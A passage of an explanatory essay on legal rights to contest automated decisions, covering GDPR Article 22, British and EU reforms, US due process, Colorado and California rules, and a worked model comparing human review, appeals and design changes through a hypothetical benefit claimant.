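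There is no specific deadline for answering a challenge either, but a general provision of the GDPR gives organisations a month to tell people what they have done about a request, and two more months if requests are complex or numerous. The decision stands in the meantime. The binding text does not require the organisation to explain why it rejects a challenge, and an organisation that accepts one has no duty under Article 22(3) to look for other people with the same problem.

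The EU has filled several of these gaps for platform workers. Under a 2024 directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, a person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of that decision and of others that software made or supported, and the platform must give a written answer with reasons within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it. An Uber driver whose account was suspended or closed would have a much clearer right than Nadia has against her lender. One driver's challenge could also help others, which Robodebt's tribunal rulings failed to do.

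### The explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Nadia needs to know why the lender refused her before she can decide what to send it. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what organisations must tell people in that position. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the credit bureau had reached its result, and the bureau resisted, arguing in part that its method was a trade secret.

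The case depended on what counts as meaningful information under Article 15 of the GDPR, which Uber's drivers had also relied on. As Rijo summarises the ruling, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A general leaflet about credit scoring is therefore not enough. The court also thought that a complex formula, or a description of every step in the calculation, would not qualify, because an ordinary person could not understand it. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

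A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

If the lender told Nadia only that she had scored 540 out of 1,000, she would have nothing to dispute. But if it told her that it would have approved the loan had she received the same pay in both months, she would know what had gone wrong and which documents to send.

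But she recognises the mistake only because she knows when her employer paid her. Suppose the lender had instead refused her because its model underestimated how reliably cleaners repay loans. The lender could truthfully tell her that it would have approved an office worker with the same income. She might find that unfair, but she would not have the repayment records needed to show that the model was wrong.

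### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. British organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, provided they offer safeguards.

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with exceptions for contract, law and explicit consent | Allowed |
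| Sensitive data, such as health | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Still restricted, with similar exceptions |
| Where the right to contest applies | Decisions based on contract or consent | All significant solely automated decisions |
| Who can define human involvement | Regulators and courts | Regulators and courts, and ministers through regulations |

Britain's safeguards resemble those in Article 22(3). The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Because these duties also cover decisions authorised by law, Nadia could use them against her city as well as her lender if she lived in Britain. A decision still counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

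Under the British approach, a platform does not usually need an exception to automate its decisions. It therefore has one less reason to hire reviewers for show and can spend the money where it prevents the most mistakes.

The drawback is that correcting errors depends far more on people challenging decisions. If software wrongly refused 1,000 people, and they appealed and won at the rates seen in Medicare Advantage in 2024, about 93 would get a different decision. Rates for British loans or benefits could be much higher or lower, but a right that people must exercise individually will not help those who do not know about it or have no time to use it.

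Britain's procedure is also less specific than it was. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, people had a month to challenge an automated decision authorised by law and could ask the organisation either to reconsider it or to make a new one with a person involved. The new articles contain only the general duties, though ministers can add detail later.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own revision of Article 22 on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments to EU data laws known as the Digital Omnibus. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The Commission's version would instead state when organisations may make them. The exceptions would stay the same, but the article would be harder to read as a ban.

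The Commission also wanted to change when an automated decision counts as "necessary" for a contract. A lender with 30 applications a day would currently struggle to show that it needs software to refuse people, since one employee could read them all. Under the Commission's wording, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. The three rights in Article 22(3) would remain, so the change would bring the EU closer to the British model for decisions involving contracts.

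The EDPB and EDPS, which had to be consulted, objected in part. In February 2026, they asked for the changes on automated decisions to be clarified (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed their approach at least once. An early draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council's compromise text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), partly brings those changes back. It restores the wording of a right not to be subject to these decisions and repeats the three safeguards. However, its preamble keeps the Commission's point that an organisation may automate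 a contractual decision even if a person could make it. The preamble also states that an organisation choosing between several equally effective automated systems should use the least intrusive one.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Debate about it has centred on cookies, AI training and personal data. The agreed text replaces the May draft, so the draft's wording on Article 22 shows only where the negotiations stood in May.

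Talks on a final law cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. In June, a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package. The present Article 22 applies until the EU adopts a new law.

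### Due process and the price of a hearing

Neither the EU nor Britain has settled how thorough a challenge should be. American courts have more experience with that question because the US Constitution forbids the government to take away someone's liberty or property without due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered the case of George Eldridge, whose disability benefits officials had stopped without a hearing. The court weighed three things:

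- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost

Eldridge lost because the court reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, that officials could usually rely on medical reports, and that recipients could see the agency's evidence and answer it in writing before payments stopped. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. Nadia's housing benefit is more like the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, and she had none of the written protections that persuaded the court in Eldridge's case.

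The software in her city flags 600 claims, 450 of them honest. Suppose a phone call before each stop costs €15 and would save 300 honest claimants. The calls would cost €9,000, or €30 for each mistake avoided, which is far less than a month's rent. Full hearings at €500 each might save 400 claimants but would cost €300,000. That is €291,000 more than the calls, or €2,910 for each of the 100 additional mistakes avoided. Under the test, the calls are clearly worth making and the hearings are debatable.

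An agency has to know its error rate to use the test honestly. The two sides in *Mathews* could not agree on one. Depending on how they counted, officials had reversed 58.6% of certain appealed decisions or 3.3% of decisions overall. Medicare Advantage's reversal rate presents much the same difficulty. The court also looked at the risk of error in most cases rather than in exceptional ones. An agency could therefore defend a procedure that works well for salaried people even if it regularly fails the few whose employers pay late.

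Soon after the ruling, the law professor Jerry Mashaw objected that the court had reduced fair procedure to accuracy and cost and neglected dignity. In his view, a hearing can be worth having even if it rarely changes the result. That is a good reason to let Nadia speak to someone, but it doesn't settle how many hearings the city should pay for. The American test also doesn't help her against her lender, because constitutional due process generally binds only the government.

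### Four models of contestation

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, another law professor, argue that the United States should create a right to contest automated decisions, including those made by private companies. They distinguish four models by whether the law sets detailed rules or a broad standard, and whether it provides only a procedure or also a substantive right that the person can enforce.

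| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | US copyright takedowns | US credit card disputes |
| Broad standard | GDPR Article 22(3) | EU "right to be forgotten" |

Credit card disputes show how specific a right can be. An American cardholder has 60 days after the card company sends a bill to report an error in writing. The company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. It cannot try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The law also lists what counts as a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived, so the customer does not have to persuade the company that the complaint qualifies.

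Copyright takedowns also have detailed rules, but these mainly cover who must send what to whom. If a website removes a video after a copyright complaint, the person who posted it can send a counter-notice. The site normally restores the video after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant goes to court. The process is cheap because the site does not have to decide who is right. However, a person who fears a lawsuit may prefer to leave the video offline.

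Under the right to be forgotten, Europeans can ask a search engine to remove certain results about them. In each case, the search engine has to weigh the person's substantive claim to privacy against the public's interest in the information.

A right modelled on credit card disputes would suit Nadia best. The law could list wages recorded in the wrong month as an error, require the city to keep paying her benefit while it investigates, and set a deadline. Such rules work less well for mistakes nobody has foreseen, and a dishonest claimant would keep the benefit during the investigation. A broad standard covers unforeseen mistakes but lets the organisation decide what a fair review is, which is the main weakness of Article 22(3). A law could combine the two, with precise rules on time and evidence and a general clause for unlisted errors.

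### Evidence that overturns a decision

Better procedures help only if the person has something to present to the reviewer. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish between changing a past decision and getting a better one next time. Many explanations are designed to help with the second. If a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income were $5,000 higher, the applicant learns what to aim for, but this is little use if they believe the refusal was wrong.

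Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define more exactly what it means for a decision to be wrong. In the case of Nadia's benefit, let *y* be 1 if a claimant hides income and 0 if not. The city cannot observe *y*, so it estimates the probability that *y* = 1 from its records and flags the claim if the estimate is above a threshold, here 0.70. Such a flag can be wrong in two ways:

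- It is normatively incorrect if *y* = 0, because the claimant has hidden nothing.
- It is epistemically incorrect if the true probability, given accurate data about the claimant, is 0.70 or less.

The city treats Nadia's score of 82 as a probability of 0.82 and flags her. If her wages were recorded in the right months, the probability might be 0.10, so the flag is both epistemically and normatively incorrect. Suppose a neighbour received €3,000 from a former employer as compensation for an injury, which the city does not count as income. The neighbour's record is accurate, and 80% of people with a similar record are hiding income. The flag on the neighbour's claim is then epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

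Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The first is evidence that data about the person is incorrect, such as Nadia's payslips. The second is evidence that the model did not use and that overrules its prediction, such as a letter confirming the neighbour's compensation. The third is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the person. If the city could have chosen any of five equally accurate models and only two would have flagged a claim, the flag resulted from an arbitrary choice of model.

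Multiplicity is the hardest of the three to use. A claimant cannot train five models, so the city would have to train them and disclose the results. Reversing every flag on which the models disagree would also let off some people who are hiding income. It would be more reasonable for an officer to investigate those flags before stopping any money.

Standard explanations rarely provide such evidence. Suppose an explanation shows that an applicant would be more likely to get a loan by asking for a larger amount. This looks absurd and suggests that the model is wrong about somebody with similar data, but it does not show an error about this applicant. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, explanations of this kind can only establish that the model is wrong in some similar case. They argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to the stronger evidence.

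Their approach deliberately accepts the decision-maker's own aims and threshold. That makes it practical, since a lender has reason to correct a decision that fails by its own standards, and most disputes never reach a court. But it leaves out some of the most serious complaints, which are about the standards themselves. A claimant may think, for example, that a threshold of 0.70 leads to accusations against too many honest people. The tribunal members who found Robodebt's averaging unlawful were also challenging the standard, not its application.

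Huang and Grote propose letting people test the software a limited number of times. In a test, Nadia could move half of her April pay to March and see the score fall from 82 to 10. She would then know that the pay date had caused the problem, though she would still need payslips to prove when she had earned the money. The limit would make it harder for dishonest applicants to work out how to pass. Even a few attempts might reveal too much about fraud software like Uber's, so an independent tester might have to run those queries.

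### Access to evidence in 168 disputes

The best available figures on evidence come from *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), a study of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. The disputes concerned employment, credit, housing, health care, criminal justice, benefits and online platforms. Stewart recorded how much evidence the challengers could obtain. Challengers had full access if they could get the data about them, the system's outputs and either its logic or comparable cases. They had partial access if they had the outputs or could infer a pattern from totals. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a favourable judgment, an order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

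| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six challenges that failed despite full access involved online platforms, which a US law, Section 230, shields from liability for much of what their users post. Evidence could not help those challengers because the law did not recognise their claims. The challenger succeeded in every other resolved case with full access.

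The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination law, accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of using software that rejected older applicants. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. A single applicant would have struggled to prove the pattern, but the commission could do so because it had results from many applicants. According to the commission, one rejected applicant had applied again with a later date of birth and been offered an interview, which is the kind of test Huang and Grote want people to have a right to run.

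Stewart warns that the large gap between 9% and the other rates almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and get noticed. A lawyer is more likely to take a strong case and then to fight for the evidence. The overall success rate of 85% among resolved cases is also far too high to be typical of people who challenge software. The sample relies partly on journalism and campaign groups' lists, and may miss confidential arbitrations and administrative appeals.

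The way the cases were coded may widen the gap further. Stewart classified every case alone, and counted borderline challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having no access if their claim was general. People with a better case would find it easier to be specific, whatever evidence they had received.

Unfinished cases are less of a problem. Even if all 17 ongoing challenges without access succeeded and all 31 with access failed, the success rate would be 64% without access and 72% with it, so challengers with access would still do better, though by only eight percentage points. The study therefore supports the conclusion that challengers who cannot obtain evidence rarely win in court, but it cannot be used to estimate how many more people would win if everyone had a right to evidence.

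Stewart proposes such a right, which people could use before they hire a lawyer or file a lawsuit. Evidence that arrives only during a lawsuit is usually too late for a benefit claimant with a month's rent at stake. Much like Huang and Grote, Stewart wants people to be able to change the inputs and see how the result changes, without learning how the model works inside. In high-risk areas, a licensed representative could do this on their behalf.

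### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fair

A right to contest might also matter to people who contest a decision and lose, if it makes them feel fairly treated. Experiments have had conflicting results. In a 2023 study by Yurrita and colleagues, 267 people judged loan decisions that differed in whether applicants received an explanation, whether a person oversaw the decision, and whether applicants could contest it. The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either.

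An earlier experiment by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several ways to appeal against a social media platform's decision to remove content. None made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal at all. Many participants also used their appeals to raise questions that an appeal about one post could not settle, including whether the platform should moderate such content, whether software should do it, and why the platform treated similar posts differently.

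The settings may explain the different results. Most people accept that a lender must reject some applicants, so a chance to correct a mistake addresses their main worry. Someone who distrusts a platform's rules has less to gain from asking the platform to apply them again. If so, a right to contest would have done little to reassure Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose members objected to Smart Check itself.

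People also care how a review is carried out. Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They valued being understood and treated with dignity, but also judged a process fairer if it seemed more likely to end in their favour. The three experiments used imagined decisions and did not measure whether reviewers corrected more mistakes. An organisation could do well in such a survey by offering a friendly, prompt hearing that changes almost no decisions.

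## Colorado and California: human review on request

Kaminski and Urban wanted an American right to contest automated decisions, and two states are about to introduce something close to one. Colorado's law on automated decisions and California's privacy rules on the same subject both take effect on 1 January 2027. Each lets some people ask for a person to reconsider a decision that went against them. Colorado had also planned to require impact assessments, but its legislature repealed that requirement before any company had to comply.

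### What Colorado gave up

Colorado passed its first law on AI decisions, SB 24-205, in 2024. It would have required companies that used AI for important decisions to manage its risks, assess its impact, carry out annual reviews and publish summaries, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. People could also have appealed a decision, with human review where technically feasible.

In May 2026 the legislature replaced this law with SB 26-189. Two senators introduced the bill on 1 May, both houses passed it by large majorities, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The legislature dropped duties that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes as burdensome.

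Under the new law, a company must tell people that it uses software in a decision. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. They can then ask to see and correct their personal data, and can request human review. The developer must give the company a description of the software's known limitations and instructions for reviewing its output.

Review on request appeals to companies because they pay for it only when somebody asks, whereas an assessment costs money even if the system harms no one. Some of Canada's assessments were superficial, but a Colorado employer has no duty to carry one out, so it may start using screening software without looking for systemic errors. Discrimination law still gives it a reason to test for bias.

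The law covers software that only guides or assists a decision, if its output materially influences the result. A company therefore cannot avoid the law simply by adding a reviewer, as it can with Article 22. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits.

As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's bill *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) covered work only if there was, or might be, an employer-employee relationship, which could leave out drivers whom a platform treats as self-employed. It also excluded fraud prevention, so a city like Nadia's could argue that software used to find hidden income was not covered by the law.

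### What the reviewer has to do

When someone requests a review, the company must offer "meaningful human review". The act's definition of this term has five parts, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarises. In August, the attorney general proposed more detailed standards in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), and revised them in October.

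The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The August draft adds that senior managers may not steer the reviewer and that the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. If UnitedHealth's managers did tell staff to stay within 1% of an algorithm's prediction, as STAT reported, those staff would not meet this standard.

The reviewer must also consider relevant primary evidence, such as a payslip or a reference, not just the score the software calculated from it. Article 22(3) of the GDPR has no such requirement. The requirement may be the most valuable part of the definition, because the child-protection workers in Allegheny and Colorado did well partly by using information the software lacked.

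The company must train the reviewer. Under the August draft, reviewers should know the subject well enough to recognise when more evidence would help. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. A company may struggle to provide this information if its software supplier reveals little.

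Finally, the reviewer must not default to the system's output. This is hard to check, because a reviewer who agrees with the software may not have thought carefully about the decision. The August draft would ban the use of automated decision software in the review, which should reduce automation bias. It would also require companies to record when each review took place, what evidence the reviewer had, and why the reviewer confirmed or changed the decision.

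Those records matter because the definition does not mention time. A trained officer with full authority could meet most of its conditions even if she had sixty files to clear by five o'clock. Timestamps would at least show an inspector how quickly she worked.

The August draft lets the reviewer decide what kind of review could change the outcome. In one of its examples, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its data include rental violations but omit the investigations that cleared the tenant. Running the software again would repeat the mistake, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence.

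In the second example, a shop refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. A review like this would not reveal a badly set threshold. It is also hard to reconcile with the act's requirement to consider primary evidence.

### Limits on the right

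A company has to provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors for judging this, including the harm to the person, whether it can be reversed, the cost of the review and the size of the company. The company would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. If a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing, a review would be presumed reasonable.

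Suppose one in ten rejected job applicants asks for a review and each review takes 30 minutes. An employer that rejects 280 people would spend 14 hours on reviews and could hardly call that unreasonable. An employer that rejects 50,000 would spend 2,500 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a year. But the larger employer also saves far more by using software, so the total time is a poor reason to refuse reviews.

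Only the attorney general can enforce the act, as the law firm Lathrop GPM notes. A person whose employer ignores a request for review can complain but cannot sue under the act, though they can sue under other laws, such as those against discrimination. Because one office must choose which violations to pursue across the whole state, it is unlikely to take up a single rejected job application.

Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if a correction seems possible. This grace period is fair to companies that misunderstand a new law, but it gives other companies less reason to comply from the start. A company could ignore requests until it received a notice and then start answering them. The bill as introduced let the attorney general deny the grace period to companies that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

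### The dispute over Colorado's rules

The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. The public could comment on the August draft until a hearing on 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office issued an interim draft on 6 October. At the hearing, business groups complained about the short time left to comply and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

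The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, objected to much of the rule on human review. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado on the Chamber's behalf to remove the August draft's requirements that the reviewer be independent of the original decision-maker and that no automated decision software assist the review. Crenshaw argued that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This reading omits the other three parts of the definition, including the duty to consider primary evidence.

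The Chamber has a better point about small firms, which may have no independent reviewer, but the August draft requires independence only "whenever feasible". The Chamber is also right to object to a sentence that treats a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review. A careful reviewer will confirm a correct decision, and the final rules should make clear that such a review is also meaningful.

Another dispute is over when software materially influences a decision. According to Crenshaw, the interim draft presumes such influence if the output concerned the person and the decision-maker looked at it and made a decision consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. The Chamber objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter may reach the same conclusion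 as the software for other reasons.

That is true, but the applicant cannot find out what the recruiter was thinking, while the employer can keep a record. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal expected Uber to provide the evidence of human involvement for much the same reason. The presumption also leaves the employer a good reason to have people review applications properly, since a real review can rebut it.

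The Chamber wants the obligations to start at least 12 months after the final rules appear. The attorney general has instead promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", a policy the Chamber considers too vague to rely on.

Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. In July the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined two other groups in asking the attorney general to close loopholes in the act. In October EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that companies could still use them to avoid responsibility for harm.

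One gap is in what companies must tell people. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the interim draft, graduate student Kerry Thornhill observes that an applicant can do little with being told that an employer considered "employment information". If the employer says that its records show four months of relevant experience and that the job requires twelve, the applicant knows what to check. Under the August draft, companies would have to give specific reasons, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, without figures for either.

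### California's test of human involvement

California's rules come from its privacy regulator and apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives these as about $28 million in annual revenue, the personal data of 100,000 consumers or households, and more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's law has no minimum size and also covers non-profit organisations.

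The bigger difference is that California's rules apply only if software replaces human decision-making, which means that the business makes a significant decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the software's output
- review and analyse that output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

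This is close to the European regulators' test and gives businesses a similar incentive to add reviewers. A reviewer who approves a list of rejections without opening the files would fail the second condition.

If the rules apply, the business must tell people beforehand how the software works and what their rights are. It must also either let them opt out and have their case decided by another process, or let them appeal afterwards to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

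An opt-out protects people before any harm occurs, but they have to decide whether to opt out without knowing whether the software would treat them well. Many businesses will probably prefer appeals, because they would have to run a second process for everyone who opted out, whereas few people might appeal. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, even though much more was at stake than in most job applications.

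A business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess how well someone would perform, in order to decide whether to hire or admit them. The software must work for that purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software that only allocates work or sets pay. These exceptions remove the right to opt out or appeal in some of the most common uses of software at work. A separate California measure, SB 947, addresses discipline and dismissal.

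California also requires a risk assessment, which Colorado no longer does. Before a business uses software to make significant decisions without human involvement, it must weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy. Businesses that were already doing this before 2026 have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. All businesses covered by the rule must send the regulator a summary, and the full assessment on request, but unlike Canadian departments they do not have to publish it. They must do the assessment even when the hiring exception removes the right to appeal.

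### One application in two states

Suppose Nadia applies to be a cleaning supervisor at a large hotel chain that requires twelve months' supervisory experience. She has fourteen, but for ten of those months her job title was "lead cleaner". The chain's software does not count that title as supervisory, so it credits her with four months and rejects her. It rejects 280 of the 300 applicants, and nobody reads their applications.

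In Colorado, the chain would have to tell her within 30 days what part the software played. She could then ask for the data behind the decision and find the four-month figure. Correcting it might be difficult, because the right to correction covers facts but not scores, predictions or opinions. The chain could argue that her dates and job titles are accurate and that the figure is only an inference from them.

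Human review would suit her better. Under the August draft, she could send a reference from her old employer, and a reviewer would have to consider whether it changed the result. The chain would have 45 days to answer. If it used all the time allowed, she would hear the outcome 75 days after her rejection, plus the time she took to request the review. The chain would have to suspend the rejection "where possible", but a hotel that needs a supervisor next week will probably hire someone else.

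The chain might also argue that its twelve-month requirement, not the software, decided the matter. The interim draft lets companies rebut the presumption of influence by pointing to a cut-off they apply consistently. That argument should fail here, because the software produced the number the chain compared with the cut-off. The Chamber would go further and exclude software that applies criteria people have set in advance, which could make the rules easy for employers to avoid.

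In California, the chain is large enough for the rules to apply, and nobody reviewed Nadia's application. She could find out how the software processed her information and what it concluded. But the chain would probably rely on the hiring exception and refuse her an appeal. She could reply that the software does not work if it overlooks ten months of supervising. The chain might answer that the software is right about 95% of applicants. Whether the exception applies would then depend on whether "works" means works for most people or for people like her.

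| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Any size | Above a revenue or data threshold |
| If a recruiter had properly reviewed her application | Still covered if the score materially influenced the decision | Not covered |
| Correction of data | Facts, but not scores or predictions | A general privacy right outside these rules |
| Human review after rejection | On request, if commercially reasonable | None if the hiring exception applies |
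| Assessment before use | Not required | Required |

Other applicants who were lead cleaners have the same problem. If Nadia wins her review in Colorado, the chain may correct its software, which would help future applicants. But the August draft's rule on human review does not require the chain to reconsider people it has already rejected. In California, a careful risk assessment might have found the problem before anyone applied, though an assessor who focused on privacy could easily have overlooked job titles.

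### What could be measured

Neither state has results yet. Colorado's bill, as introduced, required the attorney general to report every January, starting in 2028, on enforcement actions and the periods granted to correct violations. Those figures would show how active the attorney general was, but not how many people asked for a review or what happened to them.

Companies could supply that information from records the August draft would require them to keep. If an employer rejected 10,000 applicants, 200 requested a review and 50 of those got a different decision, the filing rate would be 2% and the reversal rate 25%, and reviews would have changed 0.5% of rejections. The attorney general would also need to know how many requests companies had refused as commercially unreasonable, and how many applicants who won their review found the job already taken.

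California's regulator could count the businesses that offer an opt-out, those that offer an appeal and those that claim an exception. If most employers claim the hiring exception, few applicants will have a right to opt out or appeal. The regulator could test those claims by asking employers for evidence that their software works, broken down by applicants' type of experience.

Researchers could compare the two states by studying employers that use the same software in both. They could give experienced recruiters a random sample of rejected applications from each state, without the software's scores, and ask which candidates deserved an interview. If Colorado's reviews lead employers to correct their software, fewer good candidates should appear among the rejections there over time. But an employer would probably correct its software in both states at once, which would help applicants in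 California too and so hide the effect of Colorado's reviews.

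## How the four forms compare

Colorado repealed its impact assessments, which were a way to find bad rules, but kept human review on request, which corrects single decisions. The table compares all four forms of human involvement.

| | Design-stage participation | Impact assessment | Per-decision review | Individual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors it can reach | Systemic errors that participants foresee | Systemic errors that appear in group figures | Mostly one-off errors, if the reviewer knows something the software does not | Either kind, but only in one person's case |
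| Timing | Before use | Before use, then at each update | Before each decision takes effect | After the decision |
| Who bears the work | Affected people and front-line staff | The organisation's own staff | Reviewers, on every case | The affected person, then the appeal body |
| Who can change the outcome | Officials who choose the design | Officials who approve the system | The reviewer | The appeal body |
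| Strength of evidence | Weak: a few case studies | Weak: published forms, little on results | Strongest: experiments and field studies, with mixed results | Moderate: large counts of appeals, few checks on unappealed decisions |

Participation and assessment are meant to prevent mistakes, and prevented mistakes are hard to study, so thin evidence for these two forms does not mean that they fail. The forms also divide the work of finding mistakes unequally. An agency that relies on appeals leaves that work to the people it has wronged, and pays only to handle the cases they bring.

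### A model of 100,000 decisions

Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and its software wrongly refuses 5,000 people but makes no other errors. These figures are invented, although the appeal rates are close to those in Medicare Advantage in 2024.

If the agency reviews every decision, its reviewers catch 30% of the mistakes, or 1,500. They also wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions, which creates 950 new mistakes:

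5,000 − 1,500 + 950 = 4,450

If the agency relies on appeals, 12% of the people it has wronged file one, and 80% of those 600 people win:

5,000 − 480 = 4,520

If the agency cuts the error rate from 5% to 4% by changing the software's design, 4,000 mistakes remain. The idea for the change could come from a caseworker who took part in the design or from an impact assessment. Neither form corrects anything until somebody changes the system, so the model combines them.

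The next table shows how many mistakes remain under other assumptions. In its last two rows, the design change again removes a fifth of the mistakes.

| Assumption changed | Review | Appeals | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,450 | 4,520 | 4,000 |
| Reviewers catch 40% of mistakes | 3,950 | 4,520 | 4,000 |
| Reviewers wrongly reverse 2% of correct decisions | 5,400 | 4,520 | 4,000 |
| 30% of the people wronged appeal | 4,450 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
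| Design change cuts the error rate only to 4.7% | 4,450 | 4,520 | 4,700 |
| Software wrongly refuses 20,000 people | 14,800 | 18,080 | 16,000 |
| Software wrongly refuses 1,000 people | 1,690 | 904 | 800 |

Review and appeals give such similar results that review would do worse than appeals if reviewers caught 28% of mistakes instead of 30%. There are 19 correct decisions for every mistake, so reviewers who catch 30% of mistakes do more harm than good once they wrongly reverse about 1.6% of correct decisions.

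Review helps most when the software is bad. When the software wrongly refuses only 1,000 people, reviewers leave more mistakes than they found. This fits Green's argument that an agency whose software needs many overrides should improve the software or stop using it.

The design change looks good partly because the model assumes that it works. Amsterdam's attempt to correct Smart Check removed one bias in testing, but the opposite bias appeared in the pilot. If the agency had only an even chance of reaching 4% and otherwise gained nothing, it would make 4,500 mistakes on average, about as many as with review or appeals.

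The model also overstates the benefit of appeals, because it assumes that only people with a good case file one. Aziz Huq, a law professor, warns in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that appeals can increase the total number of mistakes if people whom the software rightly refused also appeal and win. Suppose the software rightly refused 15,000 people, 12% of them appeal, and 20% of those appeals succeed. Appeals then create 360 new mistakes and correct 480, which leaves 4,880. If more than 27% of the appeals by rightly refused people succeeded, the total number of mistakes would rise.

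### Delay and unequal appeals

The model counts the 480 people who win their appeals as unharmed. If each appeal takes 60 days, they go without their benefit for a total of 28,800 days. But if review adds one day to every decision, people wait an extra 100,000 days in total, mostly for decisions the software had got right. A day's wait is much easier to bear than two months without rent money, so the totals alone do not show which delay is worse.

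An average filing rate can also hide large differences between people. Suppose half of the 5,000 people wronged are fairly well off and half are poor. If 20% of the first group and 4% of the second appeal, 400 well-off people and 80 poor people win, and the total is still 480.

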